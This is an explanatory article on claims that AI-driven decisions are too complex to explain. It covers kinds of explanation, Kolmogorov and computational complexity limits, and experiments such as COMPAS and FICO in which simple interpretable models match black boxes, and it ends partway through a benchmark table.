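# When AI systems and their operators say a decision is too complex to explain

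## What a claim of excessive complexity says

Banks, insurers, courts and welfare agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, how long a patient's insurance cover lasts and which defendants go free before trial. People who receive an unfavorable decision usually want to know the reason. Sometimes the system or its operator tells them that the reasoning is too complex to explain. Such a statement is a complexity claim. The operator is the company or public body that builds, sells or uses the system and is responsible for its decisions.

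It matters a good deal whether such a claim is true. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, uses a definition common in the study of public administration, in which accountability requires information about what someone did, an explanation or justification of it, and the possibility of consequences. A claim that a decision is too complex to explain stops this process at the second step. It also makes the decision very difficult to appeal, because people cannot contest grounds they have not seen.

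### Written rules and learned models

"Refuse any applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of yearly income" is a written rule. Somebody chose the 40 per cent limit and can defend it or be criticised for failing to. A program may contain millions of lines of such rules, but people still wrote its parts for a purpose.

A learned model is built differently. The developer picks a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and supplies past cases whose results are known, such as 200,000 old loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. A training procedure runs the cases through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the known results, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. No person chooses the weights, although people do choose the data, the formula and the measure of error.

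The makers of a trained model may be unable to say what each part does, because training sets the weights. It might leave one weight at 0.03 because that value, combined with all the others, lowered the error, and no design document would explain it. A neural network stacks simple units in layers, so the later units work on combinations of combinations. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) imagine a network that sorts pictures with dogs from pictures without. One of its intermediate quantities might be the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's, multiplied by a third and by the cube root of a fourth. That quantity may be decisive, but no human language has a word for it. Anyone who has the model file can print every weight and retrace every multiplication and still not understand why the network classified a picture as it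 did.

Chesterman (2020) recounts in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that the programmers of AlphaGo, the Google system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not explain how it arrived at its strategies. Some learned systems can be explained, though, because a training procedure can also produce three if-then rules, or a card on which a clerk adds up points.

### Four statements that sound alike

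"It is too complex to explain" can mean that nobody can explain the decision, that the speaker cannot explain it, that the listener would not understand the explanation, or that the speaker will not give one. Much of the later literature sorts these meanings by the three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell identified in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016): deliberate secrecy by companies and states, a lack of expertise among those affected (reading code is a specialist skill), and real technical complexity, where the mathematics of a learned model at full scale does not match the way people reason. In her example, a network that reads handwritten digits does not split the task into finding a bar, a loop or a diagonal, as a person explaining it would.

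"We will not tell you" is plain secrecy. The best-known case is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) concluded from the score's documentation that people could interpret the model if its owner published it. "You would not understand it" is a claim about expertise. A defendant may not understand the model, but a statistician hired by the defendant's lawyer might. Chesterman argues that neither secrecy nor the need for expertise poses a new problem for the law, because courts can order secrets to be disclosed and call experts on specialist matters. Deep learning may be different, and may call for new forms of explanation or for keeping some decisions away from machines.

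Someone who says "nobody can explain this" is claiming what Burrell describes as technical complexity. This is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because the speaker has to know that everyone else would also fail to explain the decision.

"We cannot explain it" does not fit neatly into her scheme. It describes the operator, who may have bought the system from a vendor, lost the staff who built it, or never examined it. Officials in Arkansas struggled in court to explain a formula for allotting home care, though it was a written rule, not a neural network. An operator who cannot explain a system, or who has a secret to keep, has an obvious motive to say that nobody can explain it, which invites no further questions. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay, the law professor Cofone suggests asking how many people the system approved and refused in each group, and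 how often it was wrong. The system's complexity does not excuse an operator from answering either question.

### What counts as explaining

The word "explain" is as ambiguous as "too complex". In an invented case, a bank refuses Ana a loan. Its model scores her using 800 small decision trees, each of which adds or subtracts a few points based on a handful of yes-or-no questions about her file. The bank requires 600 points, and Ana scored 588.

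The complexity claim is true for a *mechanism explanation*, which is an account of the computation that produced the output. Here that account would have to cover 800 paths. The bank can print them, but Ana could not follow the printout, and the bank's chief statistician would do little better. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once.

The *principal reasons* for a decision are the few factors that weighed most in it. The bank can swap each entry in Ana's file for a typical value and see how far the score moves. Suppose her debts lowered her score by 31 points, two missed payments lowered it by 22, and nothing else lowered it by more than 5. That explanation is short, and she can check whether the missed payments happened.

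A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have to be different for the decision to change. The bank lowers the debt entry by $1,000, runs the model again and gets 603, so Ana would have received the loan with that much less debt. The bank can learn this by running the model twice, without looking inside it.

A *justification of the system as a whole* covers why the bank scores people with this model, which loans the model was trained on, how often it errs and about whom, and which alternatives the bank tried and rejected. All of this concerns the bank's choices rather than any single applicant, so the bank can explain it even though the model has 800 trees.

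These substitutes have weaknesses. The principal reasons depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If Ana were compared with a typical successful applicant instead of a typical applicant, her missed payments might rank first. When factors interact, there may be no single right way to divide the points between them. Many counterfactuals are true at once. Rudin also objects that the smallest change differs from person to person and that the method cannot weigh facts outside the database.

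An explanation can also sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without matching what drove the output. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she worked with, so a rule that cites race could reproduce most of the model's predictions and still be a false explanation of them, because the model never uses race.

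Even so, Ana's case shows that much can still be explained when a claim of complexity is true. The bank is right about the complexity of the trees, but that doesn't excuse it for not mentioning the debt.

### Three views of complexity

One view is that an accurate model has to be complex. The world is complicated, so a model that captures it will be too, and a simpler one will make more mistakes, which also hurt people. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes the physicists Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson, who expect such a trade-off in general when a neural network is involved. Recent measurements do show interpretable models performing worse. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen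 negative one.) *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, found a gap of 0.014 in accuracy, which is small but amounts to 140 more errors over 10,000 decisions. The kidney study also suggests that a complex model may do better on some of the cases that the interpretable models leave undecided. Someone who holds this view can point to medicine, where regulators approve drugs on the basis of trials without knowing exactly how the drugs work, and propose checking a system's accuracy instead of its reasons.

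Others hold that complexity is usually a choice or a pretext. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful entries, such as credit files and criminal records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she reports, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the models and correct the data brought significant gains. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes an older case at Fair Isaac, where the credit-score designer Bruce Hoadley tried many ways of making his models more complex and saw no gain in performance. Rudin says companies sell black boxes because nobody can charge per prediction for a rule that fits on a card. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, in *The Black Box Society* (2015), puts more weight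 on trade-secret law and deliberate obfuscation, and defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". Rudin concedes that interpretable models take expert labour to build and that there may be a field where only a black box will work, though she had not met one.

The two camps disagree less about the numbers than their rhetoric suggests. Both could accept that interpretable models are a point or two less accurate on tabular data and still disagree about whether interpretability is worth that loss. *Improving Explanations* (2026) reports that the sceptics attribute much of the confusion to the lack of an objective measure of interpretability. We can't conclude much about large language models from the loan and kidney examples, because nobody has an equally capable model simple enough to fit on a card.

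Joshua Kroll, then a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that it is a category error to call a system inscrutable because its mechanism is hard to follow. Somebody decided that the system was fit for a purpose and had grounds for that decision. An outsider can therefore understand the system through its design, by asking who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered and how they know that the system meets them. An outsider can also measure inputs, outputs and outcomes without access to the design. Advertising companies, for example, may be unable to say why one person saw a particular advertisement, but they know whether the system is profitable. Kroll grants that learned models are generally difficult to understand as mechanisms, but he calls it malpractice for an operator to apply one to people without working out what it should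 capture.

This argument seems right about operators, and it means they can't use "we cannot explain it" as an excuse. It helps Ana less, because Kroll doubts that an individual right to explanation is a remedy at all. An applicant with a wrong entry in her file would get a sound account of the bank's validation process but might never hear about the entry. The argument also fits a credit score better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose makers decide few of its purposes in advance.

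### The comparison with people

People readily give reasons for their decisions, and the reasons are often wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked why, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when the interviewer raised it. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons report a plausible cause rather than observing their own thinking.

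They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people can never report accurately. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984 for restoring verbal reports as a rich source of data. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats this dispute as typical of how polarised the subject is. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that the usual reading of the stocking study confuses introspection on a process with knowledge of what caused it. That distinction may defend introspection, but it is little help to a refused applicant, who is asking what caused the refusal.

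In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use findings like these to argue that machines are held to a higher standard than people. A loan officer may decide largely on how much he likes an applicant in the first few seconds and then cite her income, and nobody demands a scan of his brain. Yet a committee of the British House of Lords proposed in 2018 to hold back AI systems with a substantial effect on people's lives until they could give a full and satisfactory explanation. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should meet the standard set for people, which is to give ordinary practical reasons: which factors counted, how much, and what would have changed the result.

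Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that people design algorithms and can redesign them, which nobody can do with a brain, and that this control brings a greater duty to examine their inner workings. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. The useful explanation is that the design relied on a single sensor, which failed, not that the stability system "believed" the nose was too high. They add that some networks have no ordinary reasons to report, because quantities like the one in the dog classifier don't correspond to any belief that anyone could state.

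In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are just as opaque as AI systems but denies that this settles the matter. Human opacity is much the same from one person to the next, and long experience has taught everyone roughly what it can lead to. AI systems vary with their data and goals and change quickly, so their hidden workings may produce surprises, including new forms of discrimination. This looks like the stronger reply because it holds even if the psychological claims about human opacity are entirely right. It also makes the case for scrutiny depend on a system's track record, so a narrow credit model with decades of results would need less scrutiny than a new system.

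The psychological evidence does little to help an operator. If people's fluent reasons can be wrong, so can a machine's, and language models explain themselves very fluently. The charge of double standards does not excuse silence either. The standard that Zerilli and colleagues defend still requires an explanation to give the main factors and what would have changed the outcome. A loan officer who told Ana only that his thinking was too complex to explain would not meet it.

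## What mathematics shows about short explanations

The claim that nobody can explain a decision rules out every possible explanation. Mathematicians can make this claim precise using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces an object exactly. Andrey Kolmogorov published the idea in 1963. A million zeros have a very low complexity, since one line of code prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, since the program would have to contain nearly the whole record. Changing the programming language changes the figure by at most the length of a translator between the two languages.

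### Most tables have no short description

A system might approve or refuse applicants based on 20 yes-or-no facts about each. Those facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, so a table with one bit per combination describes the system's decisions completely.

Fewer than one in 1,024 such tables have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the table itself. Such a description can be at most 1,048,565 bits long, and there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁶⁶ strings of that length or shorter. Each string describes at most one table, and there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ tables. By the same count, fewer than one table in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. If AI systems were tables picked at random, the complexity claim would be true of nearly all of them.

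A trained model's file is itself a description of how the model decides, and it is far shorter than a table listing the decision for every possible applicant. With 100 yes-or-no facts per applicant, that table would have about 10³⁰ rows, so any model that fits on a computer is tiny by comparison.

The data also have patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that if the known results in a large dataset are random, no model of limited size can fit them appreciably better than guessing. They then used trained networks to compress the results in real datasets, counting the network and the decompression code as part of the compressed size. The compressed version was smaller than the plain list of results for most of the tables they tried and for two standard image collections. A lender's records presumably have patterns too, because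 a bank would have no use for a model if debts and missed payments had no bearing on default.

Neural networks also favour simple functions before they see any data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, each a table of 128 bits. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which table it computed. Simple tables, as judged by a compression algorithm, came up far more often than they would if all tables were equally likely. Even when the researchers adjusted the network to weaken this preference, they estimated that the simplest tables were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. They also trained networks on 64 rows and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the strong preference made fewer errors than the one with the weakened preference.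 A learner that picked at random among all the tables fitting the training rows did no better than chance. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

These networks were tiny, and "simple" here only means compressible. A 100-gigabyte language model is a very short description of its own behaviour compared with a table of every possible prompt and reply, but nobody could read it.

### Length against error

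So far the description has had to be exact. Suppose instead that a one-line rule gives the same answer as the system on 95 per cent of the million-row table. A rule's *fidelity* is the share of cases in which it matches the system. The one-line rule leaves about 52,000 exceptions. Identifying each by its row number takes 20 bits, so the full list takes about as many bits as the whole table. A shorter method is to number every possible set of that many exceptions and give the number of the right set, which takes about 300,000 bits. If the exceptions follow no pattern, no method will be much shorter than this.

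| Fidelity of the rule | Exceptions | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 104,858 | about 492,000 |
| 95% | 52,429 | about 300,000 |
| 99% | 10,486 | about 85,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,049 | about 12,000 |

Written as ordinary text, the 300,000 bits of exceptions would take around 6,000 words. An exact account of this system is therefore impractical for most purposes, but the one-line account is right 19 times out of 20. An operator who says the system is too complex to explain might mean either account.

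The 95 per cent figure gives every conceivable applicant in the table equal weight, but real applicants cluster in a small part of it, so the rule could do much better or much worse on them. A rule can also match the output without being faithful, as Rudin's example of the arrest model and race showed. The applicant in front of the bank may also be one of the exceptions, though the bank can at least check that by applying the rule to her file.

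The same sum, the length of the rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors, can also serve as a theory of what networks learn. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) point out that the rule is counted only once, while the bits for errors add up with every case. A refinement that takes 2,000 bits to state and saves a hundredth of a bit per case therefore reduces the total only after 200,000 cases. They tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable hint to the right answer, which depended on shape. As the amount of data changed, the networks relied on different features in the order the theory predicted.

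This gives operators a good reason for complexity. A bank with millions of records can justify refinements that a small lender can't. But refinements justified only at that scale save little per case relative to their length, so an explanation that omits them may be almost as faithful to the model. How well short rules compare with real models has to be tested by experiment.

### Arguments that explanation is impossible

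Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that explanation has fundamental limits. Rao defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and is simple enough for people to interpret, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. The central result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output from the model on at least one input.

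The proof of the Complexity Gap Theorem is short. If a simpler explanation agreed with the model on every input, its program would also be a program for the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation. The theorem is correct, but it only restates the definition of complexity as the length of the shortest program. A companion theorem, that a perfect explanation needs exactly the complexity of the model, restates it again. Neither theorem shows how often a shorter explanation fails. The Complexity Gap Theorem holds whether the explanation is wrong on one row out of 1,048,576 or on half a million rows.

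Rao's stronger theorem about random tables is false as stated. According to the theorem, for nearly every random table, every description that is more than slightly shorter than the table gets at least a quarter of the rows wrong. But a description of the table with 20 facts can copy 786,432 rows and give the other 262,144 whichever answer is more common among them. That description is about a quarter shorter than the table and gets at most one row in eight wrong. The proof multiplies the number of short descriptions by the small chance that any given one does well, and treats the product as tiny when it is enormous. The reasoning does hold for descriptions shorter than about 18 per cent of the table's length, so random tables are still hard to explain, but less hard than Rao states.

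Smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually with the input, pose a similar problem. Rao divides the space of inputs into boxes and records one value for each, so ten divisions on each of ten inputs make ten billion boxes. That number is an upper limit on how many values a description needs, even for the most awkward smooth function. Rao also gives a lower limit meant to hold for all smooth functions, but a score that adds up its ten inputs is smooth and can be described exactly in one line.

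Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. That could count against a law requiring a short, almost error-free approximation of an entire model. A law requiring a bank to explain why it refused one applicant demands much less, and Rao accepts that explanations can be far simpler when they cover only one case and others close to it. Program length is also a doubtful measure of what people understand, since a few lines of code can generate digits that look random to any reader.

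Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that the valuable part of a large language model (LLM) is exactly the part that human-readable rules cannot capture. If such rules completely described the model, Cheng argues, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Experience has shown expert systems to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists.

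The meaning of "expert system" changes partway through Cheng's argument. When Cheng equates readable rules with an expert system, the term has to cover every set of rules that anyone could write. The historical evidence covers only the sets that particular teams wrote by interviewing people, on the computers of the time. Their failure is some evidence that certain skills are hard to put into rules. Cheng also cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell, and the story of Cook Ding, the butcher in the *Zhuangzi* whose skill at cutting up an ox no manual could convey. But it doesn't follow that no rules exist. In a literal sense they do, because a computer runs the model by following instructions, each of which a programmer can read, although there are far too many of them. The argument therefore needs a limit on length. With that limit, its conclusion is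 that no short description exists, which Cheng does not prove.

The last step also has a gap. Some of a language model's valuable abilities could have short rules even if no readable set of rules covered everything the model can do. Addition, for example, is useful, and schoolchildren learn the rule for it.

Cheng also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to rule out models that explain themselves. The theorem limits what a consistent formal system can prove about arithmetic, but it doesn't prevent a program from describing itself. Programmers have written many short programs that print their own code. Cheng still thinks partial explanations of how models work are valuable for science and safety.

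### Why nobody can prove that no short explanation exists

Both arguments would be easier to settle if someone could measure a model's Kolmogorov complexity, but no general method for doing so can exist. Suppose a program a million bits long could work out the complexity of any string. A programmer could add a few lines that go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above ten million bits, and print it. The whole program would be barely longer than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program under ten million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the measuring program cannot exist.

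Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that proofs face the same obstacle. For any fixed set of mathematical axioms, there is a level of complexity that nobody can prove any particular string exceeds, even though all but a finite number of strings do exceed it. Goldblum and colleagues write that a large Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to verify.

Anyone who finds a short program that reproduces a string has shown that the string's complexity is low. Similarly, anyone who produces a short explanation that works has refuted the claim that a decision is too complex to explain, but in general that claim cannot be proved.

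Operators can still prove narrower claims. In the system with 20 facts, there are 9,920 conditions that combine up to three facts, such as "has missed a payment, rents and has no savings". A computer can check each one against all 1,048,576 rows in minutes. If the best one matches the system on only 70 per cent of rows, the operator has proved that no rule of this kind does better, though a rule of another kind might.

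It would be unfair to make an operator prove that no short explanation exists, because that may be impossible even when the claim is true. Making the applicant find one is no fairer, since the operator can run the model and she usually cannot. It is more reasonable to require the operator to report what kinds of explanation it tried, how long it let them be, and what fidelity the best one reached. A serious search that fails is decent evidence that no short explanation exists, though a cleverer search might still find one. An operator that has not searched has only its own impression of the model as evidence. Courts and legislatures have other things to weigh when they assign a burden of proof, but they cannot sensibly treat an unsupported claim of complexity as an established fact.

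### How hard it is to find a reason

A short explanation may exist and still take too long to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied this problem in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A *sufficient reason* is a set of entries in a file that guarantees the outcome whatever the other entries contain. In their example, an automated journal rejects a paper because it is longer than 10 pages and its type is smaller than 11 points, and changing anything else about the paper would not have altered the decision. The smallest sufficient reason is the one with the fewest entries.

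Computer scientists call a problem tractable when some method solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A proposed solution to an *NP-complete* problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which most researchers doubt.

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
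|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change that flips the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

Short explanations are easy to find for linear models because each entry adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. One can rank the entries by how strongly they push towards the actual outcome and take them from the top until the rest can no longer reverse it. With neural networks, even checking a proposed reason is hard, because it has to hold however the remaining entries are filled in. If 40 yes-or-no entries remain, there are about a trillion ways to fill them in. Deeper networks seem to be harder to explain. Under a standard assumption and for a restricted type of network, Barceló and colleagues proved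 that finding the smallest change that would reverse the outcome is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

The result for trees is odd because people usually regard trees as the easiest models to read. Every decision by a tree comes with a sufficient reason, which is the set of answers along the path from the first question to the last. Some of those answers may be superfluous, so one can test each in turn and drop it if the others that remain still guarantee the outcome. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that finding such a trimmed reason for a tree takes only polynomial time. It is harder to be sure that no other set of answers is smaller, but few applicants would care about that.

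Accepting less certainty does not make the search easier. A bank might accept a reason that makes the refusal very likely without guaranteeing it, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that finding a trimmed reason of this kind is hard even for a single tree. Such reasons are also hard to find for neural networks and for combinations of trees, such as the 800 that score Ana.

These results assume that P does not equal NP, which is still an open question. If P did equal NP, every task in the table would take polynomial time. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof found by AI. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle about satisfying logical conditions, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*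 (2026) that hardness results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true, and that the new algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. The algorithm also won't help a bank find reasons any faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

NP-completeness also describes the worst case over all models and inputs, whereas a refused applicant is asking about one model and one file. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), a more detailed study of the same kind of problem, also warns against drawing immediate practical conclusions.

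Suppose a bank uses a single decision tree and its application form has 40 entries. There are 10,700 sets of one, two or three entries, and a computer can quickly check whether the applicant's answers in each set guarantee the refusal. If a reason that short exists, the bank will find it by checking every set. The search becomes slow only when even the smallest reason is too long to be a short explanation.

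If the model has 800 trees or is a neural network, the bank may be unable to check a reason exactly, but it can test the reason by sampling. It holds Ana's debts and missed payments fixed, fills in the rest of the form from 10,000 other applicants, and counts the approvals. If there are none, very likely fewer than 1 in 1,000 such applicants would have been approved with her debts and payment record. This is not a proof, but Ana would learn why the bank refused her.

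## Experiments that replace complex models with simple ones

Anyone with the right data can test whether a task needs a complex model. A researcher takes a task that a complex model already performs, such as predicting which defendants the police will arrest again, and sets aside some of the records of past cases. She uses the rest to fit a model short enough to read, then compares both models on the records she set aside. Testing on the training records would prove little, because a model can do well on them by memorising chance patterns. If the short model makes no more mistakes than the complex one on new cases, the task did not need a complex model. If it makes more, the difference is the accuracy lost by using a model that people can read.

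### Predicting reoffending

The best-known experiments of this kind concern COMPAS, proprietary software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Defendants answer 137 questions, which according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* include whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later arrests of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which let outsiders test the software.

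Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS. The formula was right about 67 per cent of the time and COMPAS about 65 per cent. They also showed short descriptions of defendants to 400 people recruited online, who were right 62 per cent of the time on average. A 2020 replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found much the same under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. This weakens the claim that people predict about as well as COMPAS, but not the claim about the formula, which is itself an algorithm.

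*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) used short lists of rules rather than a formula. One list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. In ten rounds of testing on held-out records, lists of this kind were right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. Readers can also see that the list is wrong to predict a new arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

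Their program, CORELS, also proves that no better list exists. A list's score is the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a small penalty for each rule, so lower is better. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.35, and the first two rules of another list already add up to 0.36 in mistakes and penalties. Later rules cannot undo those mistakes, so the program discards every list that begins with those two rules. Once it has checked or discarded every list, the one with the lowest score is the best possible for those training records and that set of conditions. The proof usually takes about ten minutes. An operator could use the same method to show that no such list performs nearly as well as its own model.

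Equivant, which owns COMPAS, raised three objections to Dressel and Farid's study in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. First, it wrote that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the 137 inputs are for assessing a defendant's needs. Second, it said Dressel and Farid had probably fitted and tested their formula on the same records, which would make the formula look more accurate than it is. Third, it argued that the equal accuracy counted in favour of COMPAS, because it confirmed that the score predicts about as well as a good tool of its type should.

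The second objection is weak, because a formula with two inputs has only three adjustable numbers, too few to memorise much about thousands of defendants. Angelino and colleagues also tested their lists on held-out records. A fairer objection is that all these records come from one county. The number of inputs to COMPAS remains in dispute, since *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* still puts it at up to 137. But if equivant is right that there are six, COMPAS is a poor example of complexity, because an expert could explain its scores if the company published the formula.

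Credit data gave a similar result. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-score company, released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit and invited teams to build a black box and explain it. A Duke University team that included Rudin entered a model that needed no separate explanation. It sorted 23 facts about each applicant into ten groups, gave each group a small score, and combined the scores into a risk of default. Its accuracy was within about a percentage point of the best black boxes. FICO gave the team a special award and gave the top prize to an IBM team that had entered a short set of if-then rules.

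### Why so many models do equally well

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, built a theory on it. Take a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, find the lowest error that any of them achieves on the training data, and choose a small margin θ. The *Rashomon set* contains every model *f* in the class for which

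error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + θ.

If the lowest error is 33 per cent and the margin is one percentage point, every model that errs on 34 per cent of cases or fewer belongs to the set. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that when many models in a class are accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are accurate and 526 are simple. If the simple models are scattered at random, the chance that none of them is accurate is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or 0.5 per cent. If only one model in 1,000 is accurate, the class needs 5,156 simple models to make that chance as low. Choosing from a small class of simple models also reduces the risk of picking one that did well on the training data by luck.

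The version of the argument that assumes simple models are scattered at random is artificial, as Semenova and colleagues say. The realistic version requires that every complex model have a simple one close to it, and that the measure of error be smooth, so that models close to each other make similar errors. The guarantee about new cases also depends on which models are accurate across the whole population, which nobody can check from a sample. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard. In the theorems, "simple" means only that the model belongs to a smaller class, so it might still be hard to read.

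For a quick, rough idea of whether the set is large, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different methods, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large and searching for a simple model is worthwhile. The Florida data fit this pattern. The two-factor formula, the rule lists and COMPAS all scored between 65 and 67 per cent, and Angelino and colleagues found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, did no better than their rule lists.

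Noise in the data partly explains why simple models can match complex ones. Semenova, Chen and colleagues showed in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, through the choices analysts make when they train models. Whether someone is arrested again within two years depends partly on things that no questionnaire records, such as a job offer or a patrol car being nearby. A complex model can't predict those either, so it can improve little on a simple model that uses age and criminal record.

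### Images, speech, language and proteins

Simple models fall far behind on data that doesn't come in tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, although additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each column, remain competitive on tables.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs name the objects in photographs, a deep network won with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the best entry using older methods. A year earlier, Microsoft researchers had used a deep network to cut a speech recogniser's word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein structures in an international contest about as accurately as laboratories measure them, and no rival came close. The losing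 systems were not short or readable either, so a model that fits on a page would presumably have done much worse. For open-ended conversation and translation, nobody has a readable model good enough to be worth comparing.

The difference comes from the form of the data the model receives. An entry in a credit file, such as "two missed payments", already summarises years of behaviour, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. If a dog moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes but the right answer stays the same, so a short rule about individual pixels can't reliably identify the dog. The model has to derive useful quantities from the pixels, like the nameless one in Günther and Kasirzadeh's dog classifier. An operator therefore has a better case for saying a decision is too complex to explain when the system analyses scans or voices than when it calculates a credit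 score.

### The gap on tables in 2026

For years the strongest black-box models for tabular data were boosted trees, the type of model that scored Ana. Pretrained models have now overtaken them. A developer trains a large network in advance, often on artificial tables. The user then gives it past cases with known results and a new case, and it predicts the new result without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reported that pretrained models and automated systems that combine many models filled the top ten on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The company's own model beat the best conventional one in 96 per cent of comparisons there, though that figure does not show by how much.

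Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, ran 386 comparisons on four benchmarks that show the margins between models. Their strongest black box was TabICLv2, a pretrained model. One of the interpretable models was the explainable boosting machine, which makes a prediction by adding up points. It has a curve for each column showing how many points each value adds, and can also have maps for pairs of columns. The table shows how far three models trailed TabICLv2 in average accuracy, in percentage points.

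| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
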